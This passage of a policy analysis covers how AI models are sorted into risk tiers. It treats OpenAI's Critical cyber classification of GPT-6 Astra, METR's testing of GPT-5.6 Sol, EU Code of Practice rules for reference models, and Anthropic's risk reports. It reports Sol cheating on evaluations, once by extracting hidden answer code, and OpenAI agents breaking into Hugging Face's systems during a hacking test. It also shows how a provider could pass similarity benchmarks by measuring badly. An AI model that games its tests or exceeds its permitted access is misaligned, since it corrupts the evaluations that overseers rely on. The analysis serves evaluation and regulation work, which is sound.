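The second rule has its own difficulty. If tests give only a lower bound, a low score cannot strictly rule out a capability. "Ruled out" has to mean something weaker, for instance that skilled testers made a serious attempt and the model still fell short by a stated margin. More models also fall under the rule as tests become too easy, and two of OpenAI's four tests for High capability in biology may already be too easy. The company treats Astra as High "precautionarily", and notes that laboratory studies with real people might change the conclusion.

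The 21% also accounts only for chance in the selection of test tasks. It does not account for inadequate tools, faulty tasks or tasks unlike a real attack. If better tools had let the model solve eight more tasks, its score would have been 54 and the probabilities would have been reversed. Adding tasks would shrink the standard error but fix none of these problems.

### OpenAI's classification of GPT-6 Astra

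OpenAI applied something like both rules to Astra's cybersecurity capability. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had reached this view the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It introduced stricter security, paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all the model's agentic work for risky actions.

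The formal classification took longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary on 18 August. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first time any model had posed such a risk under the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). By then, some of the precautions had been in place for more than three weeks.

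Separating the two decisions in this way makes sense because a company can reverse a temporary precaution if later tests are reassuring, but it can't recover a stolen model. The precautions do have drawbacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Axios also reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards on the released model might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

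The evidence for the final decision was stronger than a benchmark score, but not all of it supported the decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that browsers use to run JavaScript. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark with 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better than Sol on this version and found two unreported flaws.

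The company's own experts then gave Astra real targets without any hints about where to look. The model could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It broke into a widely used browser in 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

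Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, also found large gains. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's account of its expert tests describes two targets. Someone who wanted proof that Astra met this definition could reasonably have left it at High for longer. Irregular's results might differ from those of OpenAI's expert tests because the teams gave Astra different amounts of time or different tools, or because they defined "fully hardened" differently.

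The choice of rule also affects whether a company has to halt development. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to stop further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. If this duty began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical, it applied to Astra for some weeks. If it began on 1 September, it arguably never applied, because OpenAI announced that day that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

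In practice, OpenAI only partly halted training. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had also anticipated updating the document before any model reached Critical. By the time Constantin reported in mid-August that OpenAI was rewriting it, the company had already said that Astra might have reached that level.

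### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

A test result can also depend on how the testers score one kind of behaviour. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

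Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
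| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

If a regulator had set a line at 24 hours, or three working days, METR's usual method would put Sol below it and the other two treatments would put Sol above it. The rule for uncertain cases could also change the result. The interval for the usual method extends to 40 hours, so a regulator who moved models up whenever the evidence couldn't rule out the higher tier would move Sol up under any of the three treatments. A regulator who required proof that a model belonged in the higher tier would not move Sol up under either of the first two.

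None of the treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because a model that finds a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as success includes tasks that the model never really did. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. The tasks were not designed to last much longer than a day, so 71 hours and 270 hours are both extrapolations.

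How to score a model that cheats on a test also depends on the harm being assessed. Breaking into the test system to find the answers is evidence of some hacking ability, so it would be odd to record it as a plain failure in an assessment of cybersecurity risk. It is much weaker evidence that the model could carry out a long research project.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead based its judgment that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

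### Profiles of general ability

A test of hacking or virology cannot establish whether a model is "general-purpose" under the AI Act, since that depends on competence across a wide range of tasks. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose a way of measuring this for the Joint Research Centre. They start with 14 cognitive abilities, drawn partly from theories of human intelligence, and reduce them to four broad domains so that testing is less of a burden:

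- attention and search
- comprehension and composing language
- forming concepts, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

A model's estimated levels in these domains make up its capability profile. Burden and colleagues suggest estimating them with a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels, or ADeLe. Annotators rate how much each task demands of each ability. Copying a date from a paragraph might rate 1 for comprehension, and reconciling three contradictory contracts might rate 4. Testers then look at how the model's success rate falls as the demand rises. A natural choice for the model's level in an ability is the demand at which it succeeds half the time.

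A model might succeed in 95% of tasks at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4. It would score about 90% on a benchmark with 70 tasks at level 1 and 30 at level 2, but 30% on one split evenly between levels 3 and 4. Its ability level is 3 in both cases, so the profile is less sensitive than the score to the testers' choice of benchmark. The profile does depend on annotators rating the demands consistently.

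Someone still has to turn four levels into one decision. Burden and colleagues examine several averages without prescribing one, and they leave the choice of threshold open as well. The average matters most for uneven models, as an invented pair shows:

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.25 | 2.83 | 2.29 |

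With a line at 3, the uneven model would count as general-purpose under the arithmetic mean but fail under the other two, which penalise a weak domain more heavily. That penalty makes sense in a definition based on breadth but would make much less sense in one based on danger, because being bad at arithmetic does not make a model that can design a pathogen any safer. Caputo and colleagues make the related point that capability tests can miss the risks of models with very uneven abilities.

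Burden and colleagues' framework is for the Act's lower class. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, from the same Joint Research Centre collection, concerns the capabilities that put a model in the higher class. A third study in the collection considers safety benchmarks, which could act as a second trigger. Profiles could be useful for the higher class too, if regulators compared each model with the most advanced ones instead of with people. Regulators could also use the distance between two profiles to judge how much a modification had changed a model.

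### From capability to expected harm

Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also need tiers for the systemic risks it covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May and explained that it applies parts of the older Preparedness Framework to legal requirements in the EU and California. OpenAI had left persuasion out of the older framework, but the new one has tiers for manipulation.

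The two frameworks also differ in how much harm they count as serious. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondary source, the newer framework defines systemic risk by single incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An attack that killed 200 people would meet that definition but fall short of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework. Yet Blockport's description of a Tier 3 cyber capability, which involves finding and exploiting unknown flaws, sounds much like the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, so the two frameworks seem to pair similar capability thresholds with very different amounts of harm.

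Caputo and colleagues would rather define the tiers by the harm itself. Knowing that a model has a dangerous capability does not tell a regulator how much damage to expect, because that also depends on who wants to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well the safeguards work. For misuse, a simple version of the estimate would be:

expected harm per year = serious attempts × chance of defeating the safeguards × chance that the attack then succeeds × loss per success

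If people try to misuse a model ten times a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of defeating the safeguards and then a 2% chance of success, and each success causes 10,000 deaths, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. These numbers are invented, and a full estimate would subtract the harm the same people would do without the model. If the company halves the chance of defeating the safeguards, expected harm falls to 50 deaths a year, and the model may move to a lower tier. Under a capability scheme, better safeguards don't change the tier, and Astra, for example, was still Critical when OpenAI released it.

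Estimates like this would let a company work with a risk budget, choosing the cheapest combination of safeguards that brings the total risk down to an acceptable level. Caputo and colleagues suggest that a regulator could instead prescribe the safeguards for each tier. They think this might work better while the science is young, or if the regulator does not trust companies to balance cost against risk. Under either approach, if attackers can remove the safeguards, an extremely capable model may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever the company does.

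The obvious objection is that nobody knows the numbers. Suppose each of the first three numbers in the example could be three times too high or too low. If all three errors went the same way, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 deaths a year to 2,700. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the estimate would still typically be wrong by a factor of about seven, which is easily enough to move a model across a tier boundary. A company is also badly placed to estimate how many terrorist groups are trying to build a weapon and how competent they are. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments supply those estimates.

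They think the method suits cybersecurity best. Organisations already report attacks, so there is a record to compare with, and small attacks on weak systems should show up before large attacks on strong ones. Whether they do depends on how quickly models improve. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and classified Astra as Critical in September. That left only seven months to collect incident reports, work out which attacks involved AI and revise an estimate.

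For some other risks, Caputo and colleagues accept that numbers would be misleading. The severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much, and damage to fundamental rights may not be quantifiable. For these risks, they would write representative scenarios, using the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions as the lower tiers. Where that is impossible too, they would use tiers based on capability.

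## Comparing a new model with one already assessed

Testing a model as thoroughly as OpenAI tested Astra takes weeks, and much of what a company releases is a smaller, cheaper or slightly altered version of something it has already tested. Appendix 2 of the safety chapter in the European Commission's Code of Practice sets out when a provider can rely on the earlier assessment. The earlier model must meet one set of conditions to count as a safe reference model, and the new model must meet another to count as "similarly safe or safer". The provider applies these conditions separately to each systemic risk, so a new model could count as similarly safe for biological weapons and still need independent testing for cyberattacks.

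### Which models can be a reference

The first condition is that the older model must normally have completed the Code's full process, in which the provider identifies and analyses the systemic risks, finds them acceptable and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A model also qualifies if it was on the market before the safety chapter came out on 10 July 2025.

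The second condition is that the provider knows enough about the reference model, including its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. Under the Code, a provider is assumed to know enough about its own models, but about another company's model only if it has everything it would need to do its own assessment of that model, including the parameters. Google could use Gemini 1.5 Pro as a reference but would struggle to use GPT-4, whose parameters OpenAI has not released. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

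The clause for older models covers some large ones. CSET's *How to Comply with the AI Act* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, places GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the systemic-risk category, and all four were on sale before July 2025. The likely reasoning is that people had used these models for some time without a catastrophe, so a new model that can do no more adds little danger. The absence of a catastrophe is fair evidence about a model that millions of people had used for two years, but the clause would also cover a model released the week before the deadline, for which it is poor evidence.

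The clause matters less every year because new flagship models outperform every model from before July 2025, so their providers can't use those older models as references. It will mainly help providers of small, cheap models.

### When a new model is similar enough

The provider first has to work out how the new model could contribute to the harm in question. The new model fails this condition if the provider can reasonably foresee a scenario materially different from those for the reference model. Suppose a company has offered a model only through its own website and now wants to let people download a smaller version. Anyone who downloads it can train away the refusals, and the company can't see what they do with it. The smaller version could therefore fail even if it scored lower than the original on every test.

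For the second condition, the provider runs "light-weight" benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on every benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk.

The third condition is that no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and that there are no other reasonable grounds to expect such an increase. The list doesn't include affordances, so a provider that gives the new model an extra tool has to consider the tool under the scenarios or under the other reasonable grounds.

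The word "known" is a weakness because the benchmarks measure only capabilities, so they can miss differences in behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol is a weaker hacker than Astra, so it would probably pass the benchmark condition for cyberattacks if Astra were the reference. But Sol was far more likely than Astra to take the tempting shortcut in OpenAI's hacking test. OpenAI would have to take this difference into account because it ran the test, but a provider that had not run it would have no difference to report.

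Benchmarks can also fail to detect a gain in capability. Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench, so a model much better at hacking could only match that score and would meet the condition. A comparison needs tests on which the reference still makes many mistakes. It also needs equal effort on both models, with the same tools and running time. If the provider tests the new model with 2026 software but relies on the reference's scores from 2025, the new model may look more capable than it is. Rerunning the reference with the new software solves this, though it might also show that the reference has become more dangerous than the original assessment found.

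### What the status saves

The exemption from independent testing saves providers the most. Under the Code, they must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, but they can skip this for any risk on which the model is similarly safe. The provider of a similarly safe model also does not have to give outside evaluators free access to it after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards.

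If the model is similarly safe for every systemic risk the provider has identified, the provider can skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office, which the Code otherwise requires for a company's most capable models. It also does not have to publish a summary of the report. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* mentions the publication exemption but leaves out the rest of the procedure.

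A provider that uses the status must still evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. It must also explain to the AI Office how both models meet their conditions. Outsiders may never see these explanations, so it is hard for them to tell how often providers use the status or how good their arguments are.

A separate comparison in the Code determines whether a model needs protection against theft. A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The comparison in Appendix 2 is harder because the provider has to compare safeguards and tendencies as well as capabilities.

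A model can stop qualifying as a reference, for instance if it turns out to be more dangerous than its original testers thought. The newer model's provider then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete every step it skipped. During that time the newer model can stay on the market, unless the provider has reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Six months is a long time if the reason was a serious accident. But the Code also treats a serious incident involving a similar model as a possible reason to update a model's report, and it expressly counts the two models in this kind of comparison as similar. The provider must make that update within a "reasonable" time, which the Code does not define.

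### Ten benchmarks and a margin of error

Two equally capable models will rarely get exactly the same score. If the new model had to score no higher than the reference on each of ten benchmarks, an equally capable model would pass all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. Some margin is therefore necessary, but the Code does not define how large a "negligible" margin is.

Suppose the provider allows two standard errors of the difference between the scores. If the new model is truly better by *d* standard errors on every benchmark, and the chance errors on the ten benchmarks are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, its probability of passing them all is

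Φ(2 − *d*)^10

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

| True advantage on every benchmark | Passes one benchmark | Passes all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 79% |
| Half a standard error | 93.3% | 50% |
| One standard error | 84.1% | 18% |
| Two standard errors | 50.0% | 0.1% |

So the rule wrongly rejects about a fifth of equal models and accepts almost a fifth of those that are better by one standard error on everything.

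How much better that is depends on the size of the benchmarks. With 400 questions in each and both models getting about 60% right, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, if the two models' errors are independent. The new model may then score up to 7 points higher on every benchmark. With only 100 questions in each, the standard error doubles and the permitted margin grows to 14 points. A model that is truly 3.5 points better would have an 18% chance of passing with the larger benchmarks and a 50% chance with the smaller ones. A provider that wanted its model to pass would do well to measure badly.

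The Code's other requirement should prevent this. Providers must allow for uncertainty, including measurement error, with a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when they judge the benchmarks and the known differences. A safety margin should make the condition harder to meet when measurements are poor, whereas a tolerance of two standard errors makes it easier.

The provider could instead decide in advance on the largest real gain that would be harmless, say 3 points, and require the measured difference plus two standard errors to stay below it. Medical researchers use a similar method, the non-inferiority test, to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. With 400 questions per benchmark, the new model would have to score at least about 4 points below the reference on all ten benchmarks, which an equally capable model would almost never do. With 10,000 questions, it could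 score up to 1.6 points above the reference and still pass, and an equally capable model would pass all ten about 90% of the time. A model that was truly 3 points better would have only a 2% chance of passing any given benchmark.

Ten thousand questions is too many for a light-weight test, and there may not be that many good questions about dangerous pathogens. The provider can use fewer by comparing the two models' answers question by question, because closely related models tend to get the same questions right. If they differ on only 10% of the questions, with neither better overall, the standard error for 400 questions falls from 3.5 points to about 1.6. About 2,100 questions would then be as informative as 10,000 when comparing only overall scores.

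It also helps if the provider requires the average of the ten differences to be no more than half of one benchmark's standard error. An equal model meets this requirement 94% of the time, while a model better by one standard error on every benchmark meets it only 6% of the time. But the average is bad at catching a large gain on a single benchmark. A model that is three standard errors better at virology and equal on the other nine has a 74% chance of meeting the requirement on the average, but only a 13% chance of passing all ten benchmarks separately. A regulator may be worried about exactly this kind of model, so the average should only supplement the separate checks.

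The provider should also choose the benchmarks before it sees any results. If it could repeat the comparison on up to five fresh sets of ten benchmarks and report only the most favourable result, a model with an 18% chance of passing each time would have a 62% chance of passing at least once.

### Whether small steps add up

Suppose a provider fully assesses model A and shows that B, which is slightly better, is similar enough to A. It then compares C with B, D with C, and so on. If each model is 2 points better than the last, the tenth after A is 20 points better than A, although each comparison involved a difference of only 2 points. The provision for minor gains makes it easier for differences to add up in this way, because each gain might be immaterial by itself.

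The main protection is that a reference model must have completed the full assessment process. B skipped part of that process, so the rule seems to mean that B can't serve as a reference for C and the provider has to compare C with A. A later model that was 6 or 8 points better than A would probably fail that comparison.

The Code does not explicitly rule out using a similarly safe model as a reference, but the six-month rule counts against it. That rule describes the skipped work as "exempted and/or reduced parts of the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", so a model for which the provider skipped those parts has not completed the full process. This weakens the argument a provider might make that B completed every step that applied to it, since B has its own evaluations and report. The AI Office could settle the matter with one sentence of guidance.

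Models from before July 2025 do not need a full assessment, so a provider could in principle use one as a reference even if nobody tested it under the Code. This can't produce a long chain, since the exemption doesn't cover newer models.

A provider can also assess B in full and make it the new reference. This raises the baseline for the next comparison, but it is much less worrying because a full assessment compares B's risks with the provider's criteria for acceptable risk, including its systemic risk tiers. A series of small improvements would eventually reach one of those tiers. The protection depends on the quality of the tiers, and a provider that also raised them a little each year could still gradually accept more risk.

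Drift can also happen while the models stay the same. A provider may have assessed its reference model in 2025, before better tools and new ways around the safeguards existed. If it then finds a 2027 model equally safe, it has shown that the new model is as safe as the old one is now, which may be less safe than the old one was in 2025. The Code requires providers to update a report when something materially undermines it. But the provider may not have to make regular six-monthly updates for either model, because the older one may no longer be among its most capable and the newer one is similarly safe.

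### How Anthropic carries results over

Before the EU had rules on when to repeat tests, companies set their own. From October 2024 until it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic required a new comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model it had assessed this way, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

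Comparing each new model with the last one assessed, rather than the last one released, prevented small increases from adding up without a new assessment. If each new model used 1.8 times the effective compute of its predecessor, no single step would reach the fourfold threshold, but the third model after the assessed one would have 5.8 times its effective compute and would need its own assessment.

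The two triggers were probably about equally strict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute as an illustration. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months.

An interval like this is safe only if a model can't go from harmless to dangerous within it. The original 2023 policy was meant to ensure this with a buffer. Tests would give a warning while a model still needed at least six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level, so it could grow fourfold before the next test and still be short of that level. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes its 2024 admission that its evaluations in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer. The company could not predict such margins with confidence and had relied on observation and rough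 estimates. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, says that the policy in force since February 2026 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. The report also covers a model used only internally if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models, which thus serve as the reference for comparison. In a footnote to its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic says that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that a developer would not need a new one for every release.

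Anthropic has also used a particular model as a reference. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It made this promise because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and had to rely on more subjective judgments than it wanted. Deciding whether one model is clearly better than another is easier than deciding whether either could do a researcher's job. But Anthropic's promise doesn't require a report when it is doubtful whether the new model is more capable, whereas under the Code a doubtful case should get the full assessment.

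Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on similarity between models in two ways. First, its part on misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) runs to about 60 pages before the appendix, but only about a page covers models other than Mythos 5 and one called "Model 2". Second, Anthropic argues that experience with its earlier models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the models the report covers. Its other supporting claims concern how it trained those models and what its alignment assessment found. Anthropic lists among the limitations that capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale. Such a change would undermine the argument from earlier models more than the others.

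### What a second assessment is worth

Comparing a new model with one already assessed saves the time of independent evaluators, who are in short supply. The Code even provides for providers that search early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. It names four systemic risks that every provider must consider, so a company that releases six models a year would need 24 independent evaluations. If four of the six were smaller models from the same family that qualified as similarly safe for every risk, the company would need only eight, and the evaluators could spend three times as long on each.

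Testing more often can also make the tests worse. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the evaluations, and it lengthened the interval between rounds to six months to avoid rushed work.

On the other hand, testing a near-copy gives evaluators a second chance to notice something they missed. Suppose both models have a dangerous ability and any one team has a 20% chance of missing it. If a second team tests the near-copy independently, the chance that both teams miss the ability is 4%. The real benefit would be smaller because teams often use the same tests and make the same mistakes. It is greatest when the second team comes from outside the company, but the Code lets companies skip outside testing for a similarly safe model.

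The provider also has a conflict of interest, because it chooses the reference model and the benchmarks and saves money if it concludes that the models are alike. Williams and Freund raise a related concern about a clause in Anthropic's old policy that allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They think keeping a promise to pause while relying on that clause would have encouraged Anthropic to understate the risk its models added. Under the new policy, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a Risk Report if the decision to proceed depends partly on how much risk the company's models add. The Code has no equivalent requirement for a claim of similarity, although the AI Office receives the provider's reasons.

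Comparison seems easiest to defend for a smaller model that the company releases in the same way and with the same safeguards as its reference. It is much harder to defend for a successor, because companies usually build successors to be better. Even for the smaller models, the AI Office could independently test a few chosen at random, which would check the claims while keeping most of the savings. It would need time to accumulate enough results, because even if 20 such tests found no failures, up to about 14% of the claims could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

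## Deciding whether a modified model needs a new classification

After a developer publishes a model's parameters, other companies can train it on a specialist subject, shrink it to fit on a laptop or train it not to refuse requests. The original test results may not apply to the modified model, so someone has to decide whether the original classification still applies.

The AI Act has a test for changes to finished applications. The provider of a high-risk system assesses it for a stated purpose. A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with the rules or alters the purpose. General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out, so there is no baseline for judging the change. The Act also doesn't specify when a company that modifies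 a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes looking at how much the model's behaviour has changed. A regulator can test both versions and measure the difference, or predict it from the changes made to the model. Prediction is usually faster and cheaper.

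They address whether the modified model is a new model, but not whether it belongs in a new tier. The answers can differ, because a weak model can change a lot and stay in a low tier, while a small improvement can move a borderline model over a threshold.

### Changes that can affect behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count saving a model in another file format or running it on different chips as a modification, provided the outputs stay the same. They also exclude better prompts, extra tools and new ways of choosing among several answers, which can improve the results but don't change the model itself. A chatbot's memory of earlier conversations doesn't count either, because it only changes the text that the model receives.

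Alterations that change a model's behaviour include fine-tuning, unlearning (removing particular information), pruning (removing parts of the network) and quantisation (storing the parameters with less numerical precision). Pruning and quantisation usually make a model worse.

A system can also start to behave differently without being modified. In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The alarm system sets its sensitivity according to the risk scores. When the scoring system's provider updates its model, the scores shift and the alarm becomes less reliable. A rule that required retesting only after a change to the alarm system would not require a retest here.

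### The distance between two capability profiles

Pacchiardi and colleagues' preferred direct measure starts from the capability profiles described earlier, which give a model's level in each of four domains. In this invented example, fine-tuning improves a model in two of them:

| Domain | Original | Modified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Comprehension and composing language | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
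| Forming concepts, learning and abstraction | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |

The L1 distance is the sum of the changes, ignoring whether each is up or down:

L1 = 0.2 + 0 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.8

The L∞ distance is the largest single change, here 0.6.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend L1 because it takes every domain into account and because successive changes can add up. Suppose a second company takes the modified model and raises its comprehension by 0.5. The L1 distance from the original model then rises from 0.8 to 1.3, while the L∞ distance stays at 0.6. L∞ is more useful for checking that no single ability has changed too much.

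The L1 distances of successive changes add up to the total distance only if the changes affect different domains or move each domain in the same direction. If the second company had instead lowered the level for forming concepts from 3.4 to 3.0, its step would have been 0.4. The two steps would add up to 1.2, but the final model would be only 0.4 from the original, because the second company would have undone half of the first company's change. Adding the steps can therefore overstate the total change but can't understate it. A regulator that still has access to the original model can avoid this by comparing it directly with the final one.

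L1 also adds up measurement errors. Suppose the estimate of each level has a standard error of 0.1, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Testing the same unmodified model twice would then give an average L1 distance of about 0.45, more than half the distance in the example. The average L∞ distance would be about 0.21, roughly a third of the 0.6. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that a threshold has to allow for random variation, and this calculation suggests that the allowance may need to be large with L1.

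Neither distance distinguishes gains from losses, which is another drawback for risk tiers. A model that lost 0.8 through heavy quantisation is as far from its original as one that gained 0.8, but only the second might need a higher tier. A regulator could add up only the increases, at least when deciding whether to move a model to a higher tier.

### Agreement on individual answers

The second direct measure compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. The raw agreement rate would be misleading, because accurate models often agree just by being right. Two independent models that each answer 90% of the questions correctly will both be correct on 81% of them.

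Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called chance-adjusted probability agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To calculate the observed agreement, the tester multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option in a question and adds the products. The average of these sums over all questions is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities.

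The expected agreement is what two independent models would reach if they were just as good at finding the right answer and spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong ones. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and each question has *k* options, it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1)

With four options and an average probability of 0.8 for both models, this comes to

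0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.653

If the observed agreement is 0.85, then

CAPA = (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.57

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a negative score means they agree less. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when both models put all their probability on the same option every time.

A model that spreads its probability across several answers can't reach that maximum even when compared with itself. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 on every question and divides the rest evenly among the other three options, its observed agreement with itself is 0.653 and its CAPA is zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest treating a modified model as distinct when its CAPA with the original falls below a fixed threshold, but this model would fall below any positive threshold even before modification. The tester should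 at least compare the original with itself first and measure any drop from that score. Alternatively, the tester could assign a probability of 1 to each model's most likely answer. An unchanged model then always scores 1, but according to Pacchiardi and colleagues this version predicts changes in behaviour less well.

### What similarity predicts

Goel and colleagues tested whether CAPA has practical consequences. In one experiment, nine models judged other models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because the more similar models were also better. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

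One judge, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). When an AI judge grades a modified model, it may similarly give the new version lower marks for having become different if the judge resembles the original.

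In a second experiment, small models labelled training data for larger ones. The larger models improved more on tasks where they and the small models made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, and −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

So CAPA seems to measure something that matters when models interact. But the evidence is correlational, and neither experiment used CAPA to compare a model with its own modified version, so the evidence gives weaker support to a rule about when a modified model becomes a new one.

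### Why the two measures can disagree

Suppose a test has 100 questions of equal difficulty, each with four options. The original model gets the first 50 right and the modified model gets the last 50 right. Both succeed half the time at this level of difficulty, so their capability profiles are identical and the L1 distance between them is zero. But the models never choose the same answer, so CAPA is −0.5 if both are fully confident in their choices.

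A modified model can also show a large gain in capability while its behaviour stays very similar overall. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions includes 50 very hard ones, and fine-tuning changes only 25 of the model's answers, raising the number of very hard questions it gets right from 5 to 30. If its total score rises from 800 to 825, CAPA is about 0.92 when we count only each version's preferred answers, so the two versions look very similar. But the capability profile can show a big improvement, because the model now gets 60% of the very hard questions right, up from 10%.

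Pacchiardi and colleagues think profiles suit general-purpose models better, because breadth defines such models and because profiles depend less on the choice of benchmark. Answer-by-answer comparison makes more sense for a narrow change in a field the regulator cares about, such as virology. In the second example, though, a virology test of mostly easy questions would hide the change that mattered, so the tester should report CAPA separately for the hard questions.

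### A model that no longer refuses

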